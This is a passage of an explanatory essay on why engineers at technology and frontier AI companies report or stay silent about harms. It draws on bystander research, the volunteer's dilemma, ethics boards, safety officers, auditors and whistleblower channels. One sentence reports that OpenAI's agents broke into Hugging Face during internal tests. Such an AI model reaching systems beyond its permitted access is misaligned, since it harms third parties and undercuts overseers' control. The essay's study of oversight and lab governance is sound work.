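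Few of these studies measured felt responsibility directly. In a Spanish study from 2024, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, about 1,550 people imagined witnessing an attack on a woman by her partner. Those who imagined being the only witness rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.45 on average, and those who imagined others present rated it at 5.14. The two groups were about equally willing to call the police. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) found that the presence of others had a small effect on calling the police and on helping the victim, but on no other response. Having more colleagues who could act probably makes an engineer somewhat less likely to act, but the effect is too weak to explain why a whole department would keep quiet.

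### The volunteer's dilemma

People who feel fully responsible may still hold back because each hopes someone else will act and face the consequences. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* engineers know about a danger. If at least one speaks, each of them gains *b*. Everyone who speaks also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b* and represents harms such as lost time or an angry manager.

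Let *q* be the chance that any one engineer stays silent. Speaking is always worth *b* − *c*. Silence is worth *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 engineers speaks and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If everyone else were sure to speak, it would pay to keep quiet, and if everyone else were sure to keep quiet, it would pay to speak. The only equilibrium in which all the engineers behave alike is therefore one where speaking and silence are worth the same:

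*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody speaks is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If speaking costs a fifth of what it gains for each person, the results are:

| Engineers who know | Chance that a given engineer speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
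| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Telling more people about a danger therefore makes it more likely that everyone stays silent, though the chance never exceeds *c*/*b*, here 20%. Reducing the burden of speaking up helps more than shrinking the team a little. If that burden falls from a fifth of the benefit to a tenth, the chance that ten engineers all stay silent drops from 17% to about 8%.

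The calculation assumes that the engineers decide at the same time without talking to one another, and that they all stand to gain and lose the same amounts and know this. It also assumes that a single warning is enough, though managers often ignore one warning and respond to ten. When the people in danger are strangers, it is less clear why an engineer would benefit from preventing the harm, because an engineer gains nothing personally if a border camera stops misidentifying migrants. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, notes that the model then has to assume that witnesses care about the victim and expect the other witnesses to care too.

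Campos-Mercade tested the model with participants who could pay a fixed cost to stop another person from steadily losing money. Most helped at once when nobody else could, and waited longer when two or four people could help. They knew exactly how much help the victim needed, so they were not waiting to find out whether the problem was real. The delay fits the theory, but victims got help sooner in larger groups, which contradicts the theory. This is probably because around 30% of participants never helped anyone, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

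*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but the chance that nobody volunteered fell. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew. The rise from 4% to 17% is therefore a poor forecast of what a real team would do, but the finding that each person holds back when others could act is much better supported.

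The engineers can escape the dilemma by agreeing in advance who will speak, which is the theoretical case for naming a safety officer. If everyone knows that it is Maria's job, she has no reason to wait for someone else to speak, and the others avoid the burden of doing so.

### Six structures compared

| Structure | Effect on knowledge, authority and blame | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy compartments | Engineers do not know the use, so they cannot object to it | Weak: historical accounts |
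| Sales through intermediaries | The end customer is hard to see, and the reseller takes part of the blame | Good that it hides customers, weak on how engineers respond |
| Central review boards | A committee judges the use, often without power to forbid it | Weak: a few cases and one university programme |
| Dedicated ethics staff | A few people must notice harm but usually cannot stop it | Moderate: interview studies agree, but none has a comparison group |
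| Named officer who can stop a release | One person has knowledge, authority and blame | Weak for AI: theory and accident investigations |
| Small teams that meet users | Builders learn what their product does to the people they meet | Moderate: interviews, and experiments in other settings |

### Secrecy and intermediaries

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of workers enriched uranium without knowing it was for a bomb, so they could not have objected to building one.

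Engineers who learn the purpose of their work do not always object to it. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos did calculations for the bomb on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and solved problems nearly ten times as fast. They took more responsibility for doing the job well, but Feynman did not describe any of them questioning whether to do it. An AI company that tells its engineers about a military customer may likewise get more enthusiasm than dissent, especially in wartime.

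Selling through another company can hide a customer without any formal secrecy. Google's work on Project Maven went through the contractor ECS Federal, so Google's name did not appear on the main contract. In 2020 Tech Inquiry, a research group founded by the former Google scientist Jack Poulson, reported that Microsoft had held more than 5,000 subcontracts with the Pentagon and federal law enforcement agencies since 2016. Many of these were probably for ordinary office software, but an engineer or journalist who searched a public list of prime contracts would have missed them.

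Intermediaries also let each company shift responsibility to another. The builder can say that the reseller chose the customer, and the reseller can say that it did not design the product. Companies also use resellers for practical reasons, mainly because specialists are better at handling complicated government purchasing rules. Nobody has measured whether engineers whose products go through resellers feel less responsible than those whose employer sells directly.

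### Ethics staff and review boards

Many technology companies have hired people to think about ethics full-time. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed such employees in Silicon Valley, whom they called "ethics owners". They found that ethics owners had to fit their work to their industry's beliefs that talented engineers know best, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market determines what is worth building. Those beliefs are fairly compatible with a checklist but not with a recommendation to turn down a profitable customer.

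For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations. Most described their employers as reactive, acting after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some did the work on top of their official jobs, with little reward. Ruster quotes the paper's comparison with privacy and diversity programmes, where companies had also published principles and created dedicated roles before anyone asked whether the results were more than cosmetic. Ruster also cites a study of large American companies in 1994, which found that most had adopted inexpensive ethics policies but that the companies varied widely in how far they put these policies into practice.

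*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) identified three obstacles for ethics staff in technology companies. Their colleagues cared most about launching products, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on. As a result, ethics staff took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. They were responsible for noticing harm and were resented for doing so, while product teams kept the authority.

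None of these studies compared companies with and without ethics staff, so they cannot show whether engineers worry less about a product when an ethics team exists. An ineffective team may also still be better than none.

A review board has more standing than a single employee but often no more power, because the company can reject its advice. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board in 2018 and the next year followed its advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's members resigned, and the company paused the project.

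University review boards can block research, but they seldom consider how its results will be used. In the United States, research on human subjects generally needs approval from an institutional review board, which protects the participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board can therefore stop a facial recognition study that is careless with its volunteers, but it has no mandate to ask which police forces might use the resulting algorithm.

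Stanford University withheld certain AI grants until researchers had described their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year of this process, which covered 41 proposals. Among the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Their answers may be too favourable, because the process controlled their funding. Still, Stanford asked about risks before the work began, when a project is easiest to change.

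### Teams that meet the people affected

Meeting the people who benefit from a job can make employees work harder at it. Grant and colleagues (2007) arranged for some university fundraisers to spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship their calls had paid for. A month later, these callers were spending more than twice as long on the phone as before and raising well over twice as much money. Fundraisers who had not met the student showed no such change.

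Meeting the victims of harmful work can make people refuse to do it. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly painful electric shocks, which were fake. When the victim was in another room, 65% of participants continued to the highest voltage, but only 40% did so with the victim in the same room. In a version closer to modern engineering, participants did a supporting task while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Later research in Milgram's archives found that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

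For dual-use AI, it matters a great deal whom the engineers meet. Barleben and O'Mahony describe an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United supporters came across an injured jogger. Supporters who had just been thinking about their love of the club helped him more often when he wore a United shirt than when he wore the shirt of its rival, Liverpool. Those who had been thinking of themselves as football fans in general helped him about equally often in either shirt. Engineers who spend a week with border officers will probably come to see the officers as part of their group. To feel the same about migrants, they would need to see something of the migrants' lives, as the garment-project engineer in Widder and Nafus's interviews saw something of the workers' lives.

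### Safety officers and auditors at frontier labs

Banks and nuclear operators commonly have a senior executive in charge of risk, but few AI companies have promised one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% each. Seven of the 12 scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and the policies often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so they could be higher or lower than a company's actual practices deserve.

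Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model was safe enough to release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post that October. He knew the models well and could hardly have blamed anyone else for a bad decision, but he also had a strong interest in the success of the research he led. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create a technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. By that standard, Kaplan was not independent enough of the work he was judging.

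OpenAI's check is its board's safety and security committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and can delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that protected the committee's role. Kolter is more independent than Kaplan because he does not run a product, but as a part-time director he depends on staff to tell him what is wrong. The committee's power over releases also does not automatically cover internal testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

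The White House took up the subject after that break-in. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that it had no means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's AI task force told the labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

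Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to specific deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The commitments are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

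These measures should do more to improve knowledge than to increase authority. None of the five commitments gives the internal team power to stop a release, although the September accord referred to empowering the people who oversee the controls. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety teams, so the auditors are the larger change for them. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A team could fully meet that aim without asking which armies or police forces use its company's models.

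How much the auditors find may depend on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. The AI companies will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did.

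### Whether a safety owner relieves everyone else

Once a company has named someone to worry about safety, its other employees may stop worrying. Darley and Latané included a small test of this in the best-known experiment on bystanders. Five participants who overheard an apparent seizure had been told that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, but five people is too small a sample to be conclusive. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, a 2024 study, did find that people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they identified someone competent among those present.

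It is often sensible to leave a task to an expert. A bystander who steps back to let a doctor treat a patient has done nothing wrong, as long as the doctor has noticed the patient. The danger in a company is that engineers leave problems to a safety officer who has never heard of them. The user-experience researcher in Widder and Nafus's interviews stepped back from his company's ethics assessments in much the same way.

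A single owner can also fail where a group would have succeeded. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) found that a group is more likely than one person to produce the right outcome if most people would not act when alone, and less likely if most would. In the volunteer's dilemma, if the personal downside of speaking up is a fifth of the benefit, ten engineers without an owner all stay silent 17% of the time. If everyone else leaves the matter to a named owner, that person has to speak up more than 83% of the time to do better, and an officer whose bonus depends on the launch date may not speak up that often.

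Companies can both spread and concentrate responsibility by giving everyone the duty to report problems and one person the duty to decide what to do about them. On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a fault can pull a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops if the two cannot fix the fault in time. Workers must still report faults themselves because the team leader is not watching every car. A frontier lab could similarly let any engineer demand a safety review, require a named officer to answer in writing, and hold the release until the officer does. The officer would then have both the engineers' knowledge and the authority to act on it, and could not later claim that nobody had mentioned the problem.

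## Why engineers speak up or stay silent

A rule that lets any engineer demand a safety review has no effect until an engineer uses it. Many people who see a harm at work never tell anyone who could stop it, and others resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used "exit" to mean leaving an organization or no longer buying its products, and "voice" to mean trying to change the organization, for example by complaining to a manager or organizing a petition.

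Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though they competed with lorries. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. An AI company can lose its critics in the same way. If the engineers most troubled by a police contract resign, the engineers who stay are less likely to object to the next one.

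Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives them more reason to speak up first. It can also become an excuse for staying. Writing during the Vietnam War, Hirschman noticed that American officials who privately opposed the war rarely resigned, because they could always tell themselves that they were preventing something worse. This excuse sounded better as the policy got worse. Researchers who stay at a frontier lab to make AI safer use the same argument, which is convincing only if they speak up after deciding to stay.

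Hirschman also saw that people cannot escape a public harm by leaving the organization that causes it. Unlike a driver who stops buying a bad make of car, a researcher who quits an AI lab still has to live with what the lab builds, and so has a reason to keep protesting from outside. Jacob Coxon did so after resigning from Anthropic, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. Others have stayed to argue. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies.

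### Silence and psychological safety

In a 2000 article, the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often stay silent because of their organization, not because they are timid. Some managers dislike criticism and believe they know best, so they make decisions centrally and seldom ask employees for their opinions. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless and dangerous. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% remembered at least one time they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss.

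Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studies psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or question a decision without humiliation or punishment. In the 1990s she expected well-run hospital teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they reported more. She concluded that their members were more willing to admit errors. An AI company that receives no internal reports should therefore not assume it has no problems.

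Feeling safe is not enough to make people speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined 162 papers and followed a group of employees for six months. It found that how much employees spoke up depended more on whether they expected to have an impact, while how much they held back depended more on whether they felt safe. A second meta-analysis, *When Is Silence Golden?*, similarly found that autonomy explained much of the variation in speaking up and psychological safety much of the variation in silence. Because speaking up and holding back have partly different causes, the same engineer can talk freely about code quality and say nothing about a customer.

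What people have to say also matters. A 2023 review by Morrison, as summarized by the website Psych Safety, separates suggestions for improvement from warnings about harm. People tend to feel proud after making suggestions and more anxious after giving warnings. An engineer who reports that a border agency is misusing a camera network is giving a warning.

### From noticing a harm to reporting it

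Before reporting a harm, an engineer has to notice it, judge it serious, feel responsible for raising it, expect someone to listen, and accept the personal consequences. Latané and Darley described a similar sequence for bystanders at emergencies. Engineers face different obstacles at different steps.

| Step | Obstacles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the harm | Modular code, secrecy, resellers | A developer cannot tell whether the US Army uses the company's framework |
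| Judging it serious | Harmless names, problems that have come to look normal | Shuttle engineers and managers grow used to damaged O-rings |
| Feeling that it is one's own to raise | Job descriptions, diffusion of responsibility, a safety officer who seems to have it in hand | A researcher who talks to users leaves the ethics assessment to the engineers |
| Expecting to be heard | Earlier warnings that changed nothing, concerns that threaten the main business | A manager shrugs at a credit model that lends less to women |
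| Accepting the cost | Lost pay or shares, a visa tied to the job, a damaged reputation | An engineer supporting a family cannot afford to be dismissed |

Engineers can fail at the first step even when nobody hides anything from them. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on Griffin's 40 interviews, found that developers often did not realize how many ethical decisions they made. Professional codes and ethics courses help mainly with the first three steps. They do much less to make managers listen or to support someone financially after losing a job.

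A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *p*₁ be the share of engineers who notice a harm, *p*₂ the share of those who judge it serious, and so on. The share who report it is:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If 80% of engineers get past each of the five steps, only 33% report the harm. Suppose that 90% of those who judge a harm serious feel responsible for raising it, but only 30% of those expect to be heard. Persuading the remaining 10% to feel responsible would increase the number of reports by a ninth at most. Raising the share who expect to be heard from 30% to 60% would double the number of reports. These percentages are invented, and the steps affect one another, since people who have learned that nobody listens may stop looking for problems.

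### The concerns of 115 software engineers

*It's about power* (2023) is the most detailed study of what engineers do after they notice a harm. From May to August 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what happened next. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents for about 40 minutes each. Respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and most lived in North America or Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, so the study covers contractors, small suppliers and non-technology firms that rarely appear in the news.

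One of the invitations was *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022), a post on the blog of Stack Overflow, a popular site for programmers' questions. Widder told readers that engineers whose concerns went unanswered could find another job with little or no loss of pay. Many of those who responded had found it much harder to leave.

The researchers did not define "ethical" or limit the survey to AI. Military use was the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 had worked on navigation for autonomous drones. Others had contributed to combat simulators, logistics software or a tool for finding faults in jet engines. Most feared that their work would help injure or kill people, though one wondered about "indirectly contributing to the ills of imperialism". The surveillance cases included software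 that tracked how well shelf-stackers stayed on task. One interviewee worked on face identification and could not think of a use for it free of ethical problems.

Widder and colleagues also sorted the concerns by how much of the business they called into question. Employers are less likely to accept more fundamental objections. An engineer who found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response, since everyone had an interest in fixing it, and the company traced the error to a data-entry mistake. An employee of a payday lender objected to the whole business but saw no point in saying so, because that amounted to asking the founders to close the company. Engineers who object to a defence contractor's main product are in the same position.

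These figures don't measure how common any concern is, because people who had an experience to report were the most likely to respond. They also come from the engineers' own accounts, sometimes given years after the events, and no managers gave accounts of their own.

### What the engineers did

Some engineers proposed technical fixes. One was told to add location tracking to an app that workers installed on their own phones. He suggested switching the tracking off when workers left the building site. His manager shared his privacy concern but rejected the idea as too much work. A consultant on insurance software objected that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people cover, and proposed an extra answer for doubtful cases. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

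Arguments about the employer's interests sometimes worked better than arguments about ethics. The engineer who worried about face identification persuaded managers to switch to verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team had too few staff for identification, the harder task. The switch made the product less useful for surveillance, but the managers never had to decide whether surveillance was wrong, so they might choose differently once they had more staff.

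Others refused to do the work. Some asked for a different project, which was easier for senior staff at companies with plenty of other work. One respondent's employer let anyone opt out of working on military software. Opting out can ease an objector's conscience, but it doesn't stop the project, as another respondent recognized: "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." A few issued ultimatums. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered the update.

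Engineers usually resigned only as a last resort, and the results were mixed. Some companies simply hired a replacement. In other cases the person who left was the only competent developer on a struggling project, or the departure made the client nervous enough to cancel. Many respondents had avoided the problem by turning down jobs, though one who wanted to stop building war simulations found his experience appealed mostly to other companies in the same industry. Another considered moving to another state because so much of the local work was for defence contractors.

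Hardly anyone acted collectively. One interviewee had tried to organize a union alone. Another had requested all the requirements documents for a system, intending to take them to the FBI, but did not do so.

### Quiet resistance

Some engineers obstruct a project without admitting it, which falls between speaking up and staying silent. One respondent, whose employer wanted software to get past spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor version. Another only pretended to finish a task. One interviewee suspected that the telecommunications software he was improving helped an intelligence agency track people. He thought he had no power to change a product already in use, so he did as little work as possible and looked for another job. The team that stalled the garment-worker project did something similar as a group.

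Quiet resistance is less risky for the engineer than open refusal, and it can succeed. The garment workers, for instance, escaped that particular monitoring system. But the employer never learns of the objection, so it may accept an identical contract the next month, and the engineer cannot find out which colleagues share the objection. Sabotage is also dangerous where a fault can hurt people, because a deliberately bad targeting system may hit the wrong house.

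### Money, visas and incentives

In Widder and colleagues' survey, respondents who had acted on their concerns often mentioned savings, low debts or having no dependants. One interviewee could do without his salary because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Respondents who had found it hard to act cited family expenses, dependence on the job or simply "Money". An interviewee said that people with dependants or medical problems could convince themselves that they had no choice.

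Immigration rules can make the same decision much riskier. Holders of the American H-1B visa who lose their job generally have 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. The interviewee who described this said that people in that position take whatever work is available. A native-born engineer who resigns from a surveillance project may lose a few weeks' pay, while a colleague on an H-1B visa could lose the right to stay in the country. If the first resigns and the second doesn't, that does not show that the first feels more responsible.

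Incentives limited what employers would do about the concerns they heard. Consultants felt they had to please clients to win further contracts. One interviewee's former employer had sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue. Charities faced similar pressure because donors could have aims of their own. One aid worker who raised a concern kept his contract, but the director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was more or less over.

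Workplace culture had less predictable effects. *The Bridge*, a research summary from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, recommends building trust between managers and staff and notes that people speak up less under hostile supervisors. Several of Widder and colleagues' respondents agreed, but others found a friendly boss harder to confront. One interviewee said working remotely helped him object because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

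Speaking up could also be distressing. The insurance consultant called confronting his client "one of the most terrifying moments in my life", and another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after a complaint failed. Silence may be no healthier. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a review of 84 studies with almost 35,000 participants, found that people who spoke up less and withheld more were more burned out (a correlation of 0.36). Burnout may cause silence as well as result from it.

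### What people say they would do

Many researchers predict that they would resist military work they oppose. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked those who opposed a type of military work what they would do if their own organization took it up. Among opponents of lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on them and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Fewer than 1% said they would do nothing, compared with 4% of those who opposed surveillance tools and 8% of those who opposed logistics software. In all three cases, most opponents said they would avoid the project, express concern to a superior and sign a petition.

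Of all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, although a threat is a much smaller sacrifice.

The 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven offers a rough comparison. More than 3,000 of the over 80,000 employees at Google's parent company signed the protest letter, around 4%, and news reports put the number of resignations at about a dozen, or one in several thousand employees. The comparison exaggerates the gap between what people say and what they do, because Maven detected objects and did not choose whom to kill, most Google employees were not AI researchers, and Google announced within months that it would not renew the contract. However, these differences probably do not explain all of the gap, because it is so large.

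*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a smartphone survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. The survey asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. While 74% said they would still build it, 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Yet over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The 74% probably includes some who would object before complying, and the sample was not random. The question also described a feature that could be used for surveillance, which is easier to accept than a machine built to kill.

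In an Amsterdam experiment that Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange published in 2012, an experimenter asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic statement to recruit others for a distressing study of sensory deprivation. They could comply, refuse, or report the study to an ethics committee using a form in the room. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% predicted that they would comply, and nearly two-thirds predicted that they would report it. Of the students who faced the request, 77% complied and 9% reported it. None of them had a salary or a visa at stake, so people overestimate their own courage even when they risk little by speaking up.

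### Silence at frontier labs

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, has interviewed current and former employees of frontier labs. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal channels for raising concerns. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the channels worked. Another expected that using them would bring subtle, indirect penalties rather than dismissal. AIWI has not said how many people it interviewed, and because it campaigns for better whistleblower protection, it may hear more from people who distrust their employers.

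A larger study could correct for some of this. AIWI has invited staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to complete an anonymous survey on what stops them from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. The survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

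Lab employees who speak up can lose far more than a salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Broad confidentiality agreements also discourage employees from speaking up, as does the difficulty of proving retaliation. When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, it gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a dismissal sends a message to everyone still at the company, whether or not it was retaliation.

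The same thing happened on a larger scale in early October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that one of the researchers says he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may decide it is safer not to talk to outsiders at all.

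Anonymity reduces the risk of speaking up. AIWI counted sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders took AI safety concerns to journalists anonymously. Most of the named whistleblowers in AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* had first reported their concerns internally, evidently hoping to be heard. However, a collection of public cases leaves out employees whose managers fixed the problem.

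### Responsibility, futility and fear

Feeling responsible for downstream use may do more to make engineers suggest product improvements than to make them report harm. The evidence comes from research on other workers. Morrison and Phelps found in 1999 that employees who felt responsible for improving their workplace were more likely to try to change it, as judged by their co-workers. This gives some support to the idea that engineers who felt more responsible would also report more harm. But Liang, Farh and Farh, who surveyed 239 Chinese employees twice for a 2012 paper, found that a sense of obligation best predicted suggestions, while psychological safety best predicted warnings.

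The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle*, based on surveys of federal employees in 1992 and 2010, found that employees who had seen wrongdoing cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. They were more likely to report a problem if they believed that managers wanted to know about it and would deal with it.

Fear had some basis, however. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel Commends MSPB Study on Whistleblowing* (2011), about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. Federal employees are also harder to dismiss than most American engineers, so fear might influence the engineers more. And it is more comfortable to tell a survey "nothing would have changed" than "I was afraid". *Caught Between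 Conscience and Career*, from POGO, a watchdog group that investigates the US government, names fear of reprisal and futility as the main reasons for silence in every sector, without ranking them.

Widder and colleagues interviewed only people who already had a concern, so their interviews cannot measure the effect of feeling responsible. They do show how little a strong sense of responsibility can achieve without power. The insurance consultant had lost belongings in a flood and cared deeply about the people his software would leave uninsured. He spoke up, his client and his manager overruled him, and he resigned. He said he later tried not to become too involved in new jobs, so that it would be easier to leave if someone asked him to do something unethical. His experience had taught him to leave sooner, which made him less likely to warn his next employer.

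## Reporting channels and legal protection at AI companies

An employer decides who reads an engineer's warning, who learns the engineer's name and whether anyone answers. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab finds that colleagues skipped a required test of whether a new model helps people make biological weapons, and an engineer at another lab learns that a government customer is legally using an image model to identify demonstrators. Both may think their employer is contributing to harm, but reporting channels and the law help the first engineer much more.

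### What a channel needs

An engineer's report that a test was skipped is unlikely to achieve anything if it can only go to the manager who skipped it. A reporting channel therefore needs a recipient outside the engineer's management chain, preferably one who answers to the board. It also needs to offer anonymity, because managers can't punish someone they can't identify. Investigators usually have questions, so they need a way to exchange messages with the sender without learning who it is. In a small team, the details of a report may still narrow the possible senders to a few people.

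Whoever receives an internal report should have a duty to reply, since engineers who hear nothing will assume that nobody listened. Protection from retaliation has to cover dull assignments and missed promotions as well as dismissal, and it has to last long enough to still apply when they happen. Employees also need a way to report concerns outside the company in case its leaders are the problem. Those leaders have more reason to deal with an internal report if they know that a regulator may get involved.

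### Exit agreements and the campaign for published policies

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He thereby risked losing shares he had already earned, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* More than 500 former employees were bound by such agreements, according to a post on the forum LessWrong cited in the same collection. The agreement became public in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped the requirement. That summer, whistleblowers alleged that the company had also barred staff from talking to regulators. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI's policy protected their right to do so, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

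In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture open to criticism, and protection for employees who went public after other channels failed.

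OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, before any other frontier lab. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, calling on the other labs to publish theirs. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that such policies contain no trade secrets and that outsiders cannot judge a reporting channel unless they can read about it. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026.

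### Current policies compared

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies on reporting concerns by July 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Outsiders know about these three companies' channels mostly from codes of conduct and survey answers to the Institute. The answers from Google DeepMind and xAI date from late 2025, though Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026. The index does not cover Microsoft, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lets employees report concerns about AI through the company's existing channels.

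| Company | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Promised reply | Route outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer | Yes | No deadline | Government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | A board committee, ethics officer, legal department, HR or an outside party | Yes | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | Regulators, and journalists in some circumstances |
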